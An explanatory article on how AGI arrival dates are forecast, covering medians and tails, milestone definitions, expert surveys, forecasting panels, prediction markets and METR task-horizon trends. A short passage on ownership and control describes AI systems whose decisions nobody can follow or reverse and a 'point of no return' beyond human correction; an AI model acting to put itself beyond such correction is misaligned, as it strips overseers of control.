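# AGI timelines and the control of resources: how arrival dates are forecast, and what follows if AGI comes before slower projects

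## What does a forecast of AGI's arrival predict?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people do. Researchers, companies and governments try to estimate when it will arrive because the date affects almost any long-term plan, from pensions to the settlement of other planets. They survey experts, run prediction markets, extend trend lines or model how fast AI research moves. Their estimates range from 2027 to past 2050.

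Part of that spread arises because forecasters use the same name for different events. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American policy institute RAND, attribute much of the apparent disagreement to definitions. They also found disagreement that definitions do not explain, since people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. To tell which kind of disagreement separates two forecasts, a reader has to know what event each one dates, what conditions come with it, and which summary number the forecaster quotes.

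### Median, mode and tail

People in the field call a forecast of AGI's arrival a "timeline". A timeline is a probability distribution rather than a single date. It spreads probability over the years in which AGI might arrive and leaves some for the possibility that it never does. Suppose a forecaster holds these beliefs at the end of 2026.

| AGI arrives in | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
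| 2027 | 22% | 22% |
| 2028 | 16% | 38% |
| 2029 | 13% | 51% |
| 2030 | 10% | 61% |
| 2031–2035 | 17% | 78% |
| 2036–2050 | 13% | 91% |
| after 2050, or never | 9% | 100% |

The mode is the single most likely year, here 2027. The median is the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%, here late in 2029. So this forecaster can name 2027 as the most likely year and 2029 as the median, and still say that AGI will probably not arrive in 2027, since 78% of the probability lies later.

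The median and mean differ because the distribution is lopsided. AGI can arrive only a little earlier than the forecaster expects, but it can be late by any amount, and the small probabilities of much later dates form a long tail. This tail has a large effect on the mean but none on the median. Moving the last 9% of the probability from 2060 to 2200 would leave the median in 2029. If that 9% all fell in 2080, the mean would be in the mid-2030s, which is a poor guide to what this person expects.

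A forecaster's median also moves later when a year passes without AGI, even if the forecaster learns nothing else. Suppose AGI does not arrive in 2027. The forecaster removes the first row and scales the remaining 78% up to 100%. The new median is the end of 2030, about a year later than before.

Newspapers have confused a forecast's mode with its median. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, has superhuman AI arriving in 2027. That year was the group's mode, and their medians were somewhat later. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had a mode of 2027 and a median of 2028 for the start of rapid AI self-improvement, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. When the group published new forecasts some months later, the Guardian, the Independent and others compared the old mode with a new median, and so overstated how much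 later the forecasts had become. The group complained about this in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The complaint is fair, though the group conceded that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently.

Real forecasts can have longer tails than the invented one. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate coding by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% only by 2085. In the same post, Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. Both have since moved their dates much earlier.

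### The milestones that people call AGI

The AI Futures Project has mostly replaced the term AGI with narrower milestones. Comparing the five candidate milestones below, listed in rough order of difficulty, makes its reasons clear.

The first milestone is full automation of coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) calls an AI an "Automated Coder" once the leading AI company, if it had to choose, would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. A company could reach that point and still do better with programmers and AI together than with either alone.

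The next step is the Superhuman AI Researcher, or SAR. Writing code quickly lets a laboratory run more experiments, but someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean, a skill that the AI Futures Project calls research taste. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places SAR roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Under the 2025 model's more exact definition, a SAR must be able to automate the coding and, using 1% of the company's computing power, show research taste as good as if every researcher on the project were as skilled as the top one.

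Both of these milestones concern work inside an AI company. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project tests for it with a thought experiment that asks whether the system could automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States if it had the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. Because doing all of those jobs at once might take more computers than exist, the system only has to be able to do any tenth of them on half of the country's AI hardware. Superintelligence, a later milestone, is AI that is *much* better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

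Writers disagree about how far SAR is from TED-AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects SAR to lead quickly to TED-AI, because a company can set its automated researchers to building better AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, answers that the step may depend on things that better AI research does not supply, such as data from fields outside AI. On this view, we can infer little about when AI will master medicine or law from evidence that it is speeding up AI research. The AI Futures Project calls its own model's translation from research ability to general ability very rough, so a SAR date deserves more trust as a forecast of SAR than of anything beyond it.

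The term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) comes from surveys of AI researchers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, told respondents that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They excluded tasks where being human is itself the qualification, such as sitting on a jury. HLMI is harder to achieve than TED-AI because "every task" includes physical work and the machines must be cheaper as well as better.

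Full automation of labour means that machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. It is last of the five because respondents expected it latest, about seventy years after HLMI. That gap is hard to justify. An occupation is either a complex task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap.

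The label HLMI also has an older, much less demanding meaning, which can reverse the order of HLMI and TED-AI. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used it for machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Sarma and colleagues use the more demanding definition in their summary but the older one in their chapter on definitions, so they rank TED-AI above HLMI there.

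AGI, meaning AI that does most valuable work at least as well as people, is easier to achieve than HLMI in the demanding sense, because it doesn't have to do every kind of work or beat people on price. How AGI compares with TED-AI is less clear, since a TED-AI might do all desk work but be unable to lay a brick, while an AGI might do most paid work competently but fall short of the top expert in each field.

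### Capability, deployment and social change

Even with the milestone fixed, forecasters may be dating different stages of it. Sarma and colleagues separate three:

- *Capability*: a system with the ability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it.
- *Deployment*: people have built the ability into widely used products or ways of working.
- *Social change*: the effects begin to show, at a significant scale, in productivity, employment, national security or relations between states.

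A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. The surveys' dates fall at the start of this sequence, or even before it. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". For individual tasks, they counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it in under a year, whether or not it would choose to, so a task can be feasible before anyone has built the system.

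The length of the later stages is uncertain. When American factories switched to electricity, productivity across the sector rose two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues add that capable AI might help deploy itself, which would shorten the delay further. The factory timeline is probably a rough upper limit for office work, but it may be a closer estimate for work that needs new machines, buildings and permits.

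The choice of stage matters for policy. A dangerous capability, such as hacking, can do harm while only one company has it, so security planning must be timed to when capabilities appear. Education and labour policy can respond to the social changes themselves, which leave more time to observe and adjust. In crisis exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied widely with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

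### Conditions

Many published forecasts are conditional. Grace and colleagues told respondents to the HLMI question to assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption, so anyone who feared a world war in the 2030s had to ignore that risk when answering. The question about full automation of labour did not include this instruction, which may be one reason its forecast dates were later.

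Lifland and colleagues forecast that SAR will likely arrive in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and their post goes on to argue for such a slowdown. Without that assumption, arrival in 2027 can be less likely than not. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody holds it back, and thinks there is a 25% chance that companies or governments will hold it back past that year. The overall chance is then 75% of 60%, or 45%, even though the forecaster's view of the technology hasn't changed.

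Other forecasts assume that the event happens. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the milestone was AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The superforecasters, people with strong records on ordinary forecasting questions, gave it a median probability of 80% of arriving this century. Assuming that it does, their median year was 2047. If one person held both views, they would give a 40% chance of arrival by 2047, half of the 80%. Their unconditional median would fall some time after 2047, when the conditional probability of arrival reaches 62.5%, because 62.5% of 80% is 50%.

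A conditional question can also ask what difference an event would make. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) contrasts asking whether the Democrats will win the next election with asking how a Democratic win would affect the chances of a stock market crash. Sarma and colleagues want more AI forecasts in the conditional form. An official who sees only a forecast of 20% can't tell whether a particular policy would change that probability.

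### The second date

A slow project is a large undertaking that would take decades or longer at the pace of human labour and institutions, such as building a self-sustaining settlement on Mars. The forecast of its completion date is also a probability distribution, and it usually depends on the unstated assumption that people will do the work at roughly today's pace, without AGI arriving before the project is finished.

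Whether AGI arrives before a project finishes depends on the full distributions of both dates, not just their medians. On the invented timeline above, AGI has a 91% chance of arriving before a project that is certain to finish at the end of 2050. If the project has even odds of finishing at the end of 2030 or at the end of 2050, the chance is the average of 61% and 91%, or 76%. The tail that made no difference to the median matters a good deal here, because it contains most of the cases in which the slow project finishes first. This calculation also assumes that the two dates are independent, but a long war or a depression could delay both.

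Whichever arrives first changes the conditions for the other. If the settlement comes first, AGI arrives in a world with a second inhabited planet, whose people have their own institutions and claims. If AGI comes first, the settlement's old schedule is no longer a useful forecast, because AI systems can take over the remaining work and perhaps do it much faster. Whoever directs those systems then has a large say in whether the project continues and who benefits from it. In the *AI 2027* scenario, superhuman AI comes first and humanity begins to colonise space a few years later, around 2030.

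The comparison also needs the right AGI date. Building a Mars settlement takes physical work, which a SAR in a data centre does not do. The relevant event is therefore closer to HLMI, which includes physical tasks, and the relevant date is that of its deployment.

### Ownership, control and the cosmic endowment

Legal ownership is a title that courts recognise, while effective control is the power to decide how a resource is used, whoever legally owns it. Owners usually have effective control because they can call on the police, but sometimes someone else has it. Shareholders own a company while its managers run it, and an occupying army can work a mine that legally belongs to someone else.

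AI could further separate ownership from control. An owner who hands a business to AI systems, and later finds that nobody can follow or reverse the systems' decisions, still owns every share. Mowshowitz lists a "point of no return" among the events that a timeline might date, after which human decisions can no longer, for practical purposes, change how things play out. That would be a change in control, and it could happen without any change in ownership.

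The largest resource in question is the cosmic endowment, which is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach. Almost none of it is owned yet. It is enormous but finite, because the universe is expanding and galaxies beyond a certain distance recede too fast for any spacecraft to reach.

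## What do surveys and forecasting crowds say, and how are their dates produced?

Most published AGI dates come from asking people what they expect. Some organisers survey thousands of researchers once, some question the same panel repeatedly, and some let anyone post a forecast or place a bet. The dates differ partly because people disagree, and partly because organisers choose participants, word questions and combine answers differently.

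### From answers to a year

The most widely quoted survey date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is 2047. It comes from a survey that Grace and colleagues emailed in October 2023 to researchers who had published the year before at six leading AI venues. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. Each person saw only some of the questions, so 1,714 answered the one on HLMI and 774 answered the one on full automation of labour.

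The researchers asked the HLMI question in two ways and randomly assigned each respondent to one. In the fixed-probabilities version, respondents gave the number of years until the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years version, they gave the chance that HLMI would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each respondent therefore supplied three points on a curve of probability against time.

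The researchers fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points to fill in the other years. Its probability density *t* years from now is proportional to *t*^(*k*−1) × e^(−*t*/θ), where *k* sets the shape and θ stretches the curve along the time axis. For example, answers of 4, 15 and 40 years give a *k* of about 1.5 and a θ of about 12.7 years. The fitted distribution reaches 10%, 50% and 90% after 3.7, 15 and 39.6 years, close to the original answers. The fit is sometimes worse, because two parameters can't match every set of three points. The cumulative probability also eventually approaches 100%, so a gamma distribution can't directly represent the belief that HLMI may never come. When respondents wrote "never", the researchers entered 100 million years.

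The last step was to average everyone's curves, year by year. Here is how that would work with three invented respondents.

| Chance of HLMI | by 2033 | by 2043 | by 2063 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| Respondent B | 20% | 50% | 81% |
| Respondent C | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| Average | 27% | 50% | 70% |

The average reaches 50% in 2043, so that is the group's date. Averaging the three people's median dates instead could have pushed the result back by decades, because respondent C doubts that HLMI will come even by 2063. Using the median probability in each column rather than the mean would leave the date at 2043 but raise the chance of arrival by 2063 from 70% to 81%. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reports that switching from mean to median changed the real survey's combined curve substantially, while using a more flexible family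 of curves changed almost nothing. The analyst had very little confidence that the median was the better choice.

By this method, the 2023 answers gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. They gave full automation of labour a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. Two earlier surveys had asked nearly the same questions.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
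|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey with 352 respondents. In a separate survey in late 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every or almost every human task by 2060. The forecast date for human-level AI stayed near 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys. Grace and colleagues also widened their sample from two publication venues to six in 2023, but respondents from the original two gave very similar answers to the rest, so the new sample probably doesn't explain the shift.

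Researchers gave these answers in October 2023, before the models people use today existed. The 2047 date reflects what they expected then, and they might answer very differently now. The survey can seem more recent than it is, because a journal published the paper only in October 2025, and in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still described it as the most recent large expert survey.

The 15% who replied may also differ from the 85% who didn't. Grace and colleagues kept their invitations vague about the subject, so as not to attract only people with strong views on AI's future, and offered $50 or a donation to charity. They looked for signs of bias among those who replied and found nothing large. The mix of respondents still matters, because those who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did. The reward also didn't depend on how carefully people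 answered, and the respondents were experts in AI who had, as far as the researchers knew, no special skill at forecasting.

### What the wording changes

People who got the fixed-probabilities version put the 50% point for HLMI in 2040, 17 years away, while those who got the fixed-years version put it in 2057, 34 years away. The published date lies between the two because Grace and colleagues, who don't know which version is more accurate, gave both equal weight. Listing 10, 20 and 40 years in the question may lead people to think these are the sensible periods to consider.

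The forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour are about 70 years apart, a puzzling gap that exceeded 60 years in all three surveys. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent had to contradict themselves to produce it. But the researchers assigned respondents to the questions at random, so both groups should have held much the same views about AI, and most of the gap must come from the difference between the questions.

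Only the people asked about full automation first had to estimate when four jobs would be automated (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Their most common choices were in computing and mathematics. Thinking hard about a difficult case may make full automation seem further away. Grace and colleagues also suspect that some people thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or estimated when machines would be adopted despite being told to estimate when they would be feasible.

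Wording affects the answers so much that the change between surveys is better evidence than any single date. The 13-year move towards the present came from the same HLMI question, analysed in the same way, so wording can't explain it, but wording could still affect the 2047 date itself. AI Impacts suggests combining the HLMI and full-automation answers, which makes sense if the two questions describe one event. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, which discusses a reanalysis of the expert surveys, reports that the median expert gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Those dates are much later than the usual headline date, even though the experts' views had not changed.

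### A panel that answers repeatedly

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which puts questions to the same AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public over several years. In the wave of April and May 2026, it asked about AGI, which it defined as an AI system that meets these conditions:

- It is commercially available.
- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
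- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The panel first estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of its members would agree that such a system exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster both said 80%. Panelists then forecast the year this would happen, assuming that it would. The median expert's forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster's was 2047.

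These dates are surprisingly late compared with those in the older survey. LEAP's AGI is in most respects an easier milestone than HLMI, because it excludes plumbing, construction and all other mainly physical work and allows the machine to cost five times as much as a person, whereas HLMI must do every task more cheaply than a person. The LEAP panel also answered two and a half years later, after a period of rapid progress. Yet its experts gave 2050, while the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave 2047 for HLMI. The two groups may hold different views, but the form of the question may also have pushed the panel's dates back, since someone who expects AGI in 2040 might think that half the panel will need several more years to admit it. The institute's post is also inconsistent about the milestone. A footnote describes AI that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical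 work tasks, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

Letting the panel decide whether AGI has arrived avoids the need for a test that everybody accepts. It also makes the answers easy to misread, because panelists are predicting a future opinion as well as a technology. After announcing the launch of LEAP in *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its report because it had misinterpreted a question of this kind.

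LEAP's superforecasters earned that title by forecasting subjects other than AI. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of them finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by the US intelligence agencies' research arm, and the rest did very well on a public site for geopolitical questions. Superforecasters have stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical forecasting, but 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that skill at predicting near-term current events may not carry over to a radically new event decades away. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) offers some evidence that it hasn't, finding that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most over the previous 18 months.

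The panel also answers short-term questions, which can be checked sooner. In spring 2026 it forecast the longest software task that an AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person needs. When the survey opened, the longest was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluator METR reported a model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the progress the panel had expected over eight months had appeared within three weeks. This doesn't prove that 2050 is too late, since people who forecast software tests badly may still forecast AGI well, and the reverse. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast 2025 benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later.

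### Metaculus and the betting markets

Metaculus is a website where anyone can post forecasts and revise them at any time. On a question about a date, each user submits a probability distribution over possible dates, and the site combines these into one, giving more weight to recent forecasts. When the question resolves, the site scores users with a logarithmic rule, under which they get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. A simpler rule with the same property penalises the square of the error. Under that rule, a user who believes that an event has a 70% chance can expect a penalty of 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 50% and 0.30 for stating 100%.

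In a real-money market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens by a stated date. If the contract for AGI by the end of 2030 costs 45 cents and the one for 2035 costs 65 cents, the market's median arrival date lies between those years. Anyone who thinks a price is wrong can profit by trading against it, which moves the price towards their view.

Traders have little incentive to correct prices for events this far off. A bet against the 2035 contract costs 35 cents and, if it wins, pays a dollar at the end of 2035, nine years from now. In a savings account at 4% interest, 35 cents would grow to about 50 cents by then. So if the market pays no interest on stakes, a sceptic has reason to bet only if they put the chance of AGI by 2035 below about 50%, even though the price implies 65%. Believers can be paid as soon as AGI arrives, so the wait mainly discourages sceptics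 and can make the market's date too early. The date can also be too late, because traders who expect AGI to make everyone rich, or to end in disaster, may not care much about winning a dollar afterwards.

Both methods need written rules for deciding whether AGI has arrived, and these rules determine what the date means. Metaculus has two well-known questions on the subject, usually called "weak" and "strong" AGI. For weak AGI, a single system has to pass a text-based Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns that call for common sense, do well on the maths section of an American college entrance exam and learn an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, from limited play. Strong AGI requires a system that can do all of the following:

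- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges can send text, images and sound
- assemble a complicated model car from the instructions
- score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a broad set of exam questions
- solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that the forecasts for both Metaculus questions had shrunk from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, even where the rules include robotics. They placed the central estimates of prediction markets in the 2030s. Neither Metaculus question is about AI that can do most economically valuable work. A system might do most office work for years before anyone got it to build the model car. It might also pass all four tests and still be unable to hold a job. A market can avoid long lists of tests by resolving on whether a particular company announces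 AGI, but then its price depends on that company's legal and marketing decisions as well as its technology.

People choose whether to post forecasts about AI, and many who do probably follow the subject because they expect it to matter soon. The group also changes over time, and *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* warns that a crowd's forecast can move entirely because different people are forecasting. If five people expect AGI in 2030, 2032, 2040, 2045 and 2060, their median is 2040. If two newcomers then join who expect it in 2028 and 2029, the median drops to 2032, although nobody has changed their mind. LEAP can check for this by following individuals. The 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both 2025 and 2026 did change their opinions, though modestly. On a ten-level scale, the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 rose by 0.20 for the experts and 0.39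 for the superforecasters.

Careful scoring cannot make up for the shortage of resolved forecasts, which Sarma and colleagues list among the field's main weaknesses. A weather forecaster who says "70%" hundreds of times can check whether it rained on about 70% of those days. AGI will arrive at most once, so researchers have to infer a crowd's skill at forecasting it from the crowd's record on other questions.

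### Small teams of forecasters

Some groups of successful forecasters publish joint estimates. According to 80,000 Hours, Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters who have studied AI closely, estimated in 2023 that AGI had about a 28% chance of arriving by 2030. The team expected AGI considerably sooner than it had in its 2022 forecast.

Small teams can read the evidence closely and change their forecasts within days, which helps when the technology moves quickly. But their members often know one another and read the same material, so five similar forecasts from one team are much weaker evidence than five from strangers. 80,000 Hours notes that Samotsvety's members were also selected for their interest in AI. That interest might make them better informed, or it might reflect an existing belief that AGI is near, and readers can't tell which from the members' agreement.

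### Anthropic's staff and the American public

People who work at AI companies have seen more of the newest systems than almost any outside forecaster. In August 2026 Anthropic asked its staff and American adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

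The 91% is the share of staff who chose a date no later than 2030, not the probability of a Nobel-level discovery by then, and we can infer little from it about how sure they were. If every employee had thought such a discovery was 55% likely by 2030, and answered accordingly, the result would have been 100%. Such a discovery also wouldn't necessarily require AGI, since a system might make one in chemistry and still be very bad at running a shop.

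Park's Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), describes other differences between the two samples. The polling company Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted the answers to match the population. Anthropic collected 1,334 answers in an internal poll and did not weight them. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. Among the public, 12% to 21% chose "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left them out of the percentages. If a fifth of the public had no opinion about Nobel-level discoveries, the share of all adults who expected one by 2030 would be about 31% rather than 39%.

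Anthropic's employees also have reasons unrelated to evidence to expect fast progress, since they chose to work at an AI company and gain if it succeeds. But they also use the technology heavily. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff said that it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the public. In both groups, people who thought AI would do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues therefore attribute the disagreement more to different beliefs about AI's abilities than to different theories of the labour market. The public's beliefs may already be changing. When Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in September, the share who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%.

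## How do trend lines and models arrive at a date?

Some forecasters calculate a date for AGI instead of asking people for one. They choose a quantity that has grown steadily, estimate how much of it AGI would need, and work out when the quantity will reach that level if it keeps growing.

The best-known early attempt is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra used biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her lowest anchor was the computation that a human brain carries out between birth and adulthood, about 10^24 arithmetic operations. Her highest was all the computation that nervous systems carried out during evolution, about 10^41. She then projected how fast algorithms would improve, chips would get cheaper and budgets would grow, to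 estimate when somebody could afford the training run. Her median estimate was about 2050.

The anchors spanned 17 orders of magnitude, so the date depended heavily on how much weight she gave each. Little evidence available before AGI could show which anchor was right. More recent methods start from what AI systems can already do.

### Measuring AI by the length of a task

METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes the calculation. Researchers first record how long human experts take to complete a range of tasks. They then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

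The usual curve has the form *P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *P* is the model's chance of completing a task, *t* is the time the task takes a skilled person, *h* is the model's horizon and *b* sets how sharply success falls on longer tasks. When *t* equals *h*, *P* is one half. A horizon of two hours therefore means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only a few minutes.

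The tasks come mostly from software engineering and AI research. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the human time for the rest. The human times were therefore least certain for the longest tasks, which matter most for measuring the newest models. For example, Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in February, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the suite had few tasks hard enough to test it.

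Horizons have grown exponentially, and the doubling time has shortened. METR's long-run estimate for 2019 to 2025 was about seven months. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. The choice of tasks affects these numbers. When METR enlarged its task suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, largely because GPT-4's estimated horizon went down and GPT-5's went up.

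In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold every year. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Reaching 27 hours 20 months later means a doubling every 4.2 months, slightly slower than the fitted trend but much faster than the old one.

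### From 27 hours to a month or a year of work

To extrapolate, we count the doublings between today's horizon of 27 hours and a longer one, then multiply by the doubling time. Reaching a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, takes 2.6 doublings, and reaching a work-year of 2,000 hours takes 6.2.

| Horizon | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month, 50% success | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
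| Work-year, 50% success | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |
| Work-month, 80% success | 6.0 | 21 months | 42 months |
| Work-year, 80% success | 9.5 | 34 months | 67 months |

Counting from November 2026, a model that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person a work-year would arrive around September 2028 on the recent trend and in mid-2030 on the old one.

Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time, so the lower half of the table requires 80% success. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours for 50% success and 1 hour 10 minutes for 80%, a ratio of roughly ten. The table assumes the same ratio for a model with a 27-hour horizon. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so the stricter standard delays every date by about a year on the recent trend and nearly two on the old one. Ten may be too large for the newest models. METR reported an 80% horizon of 3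 hours 6 minutes in May, and a ratio of five would cut the delay to about eight months on the recent trend.

Moderate errors in the starting figure have little effect on the forecast dates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a 3.6-month doubling time, that would shift the dates by only about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. It remains untested whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short and the true growth has been faster.

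The future doubling time matters much more, and there are arguments for both a shorter and a longer one. The doubling time has been falling for years. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the work-year horizon would arrive in about 17 months instead of 22, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 36 months (3.6 ÷ 0.1). No real system could do that, but the calculation explains why forecasters who assume the trend will speed up get such early dates.

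On the other side, *METR Time Horizons* expected the growth in horizons to slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the recent pace to the growth of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward its successes. A company can expand reinforcement learning much faster than its computing budget grows, but only while reinforcement learning takes a small part of that budget. The post described horizons as growing about tenfold a year, and METR's November figure is the same, so no slowdown has appeared yet.

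### Which horizon would count as AGI?

Nobody knows what horizon corresponds to AGI, or whether any does. Someone who works at a company for a year has to decide what to work on, deal with colleagues and notice when the goal is wrong, as well as complete a long task with a checkable result. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the benchmark measures software engineering, and criticises people who share the graph as a sign that AI will soon replace much of the knowledge workforce.

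Even within software, the horizon depends greatly on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's suite, horizons are around 20 times longer on a class of tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on randomly selected internal tasks at AI companies. A model with a ten-hour horizon on METR's tasks could thus have a horizon of 200 hours on the easily checked tasks and four hours on its developer's internal tasks.

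The gap may be much wider at higher reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares METR-style horizons with data OpenAI and Google published about real work inside their companies. At 80% success, the METR-style estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful, because Naam inferred those estimates from an index of general capability and the companies may not count task length as METR does. If a factor of 33 stayed constant, it would delay the dates by five doublings, or 18 months. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations imply. If that continues, the delay will grow.

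The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the models' earlier doublings were therefore easier to achieve. But the rise from one hour to 27 hours lies above this range, so the unevenness doesn't explain the fast growth since March 2025.

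METR's newest tasks test judgement directly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would have to design evaluations, among other things, so a model with a 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks could still be seriously weak at research.

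### The AI Futures Model

An extrapolated trend line accounts for AI speeding up AI research only to the extent that the speed-up is already in the data. The AI Futures Model simulates that feedback. Its central quantity is "effective compute", the computation used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a better algorithm halves the computation needed for a given ability, effective compute doubles without new chips.

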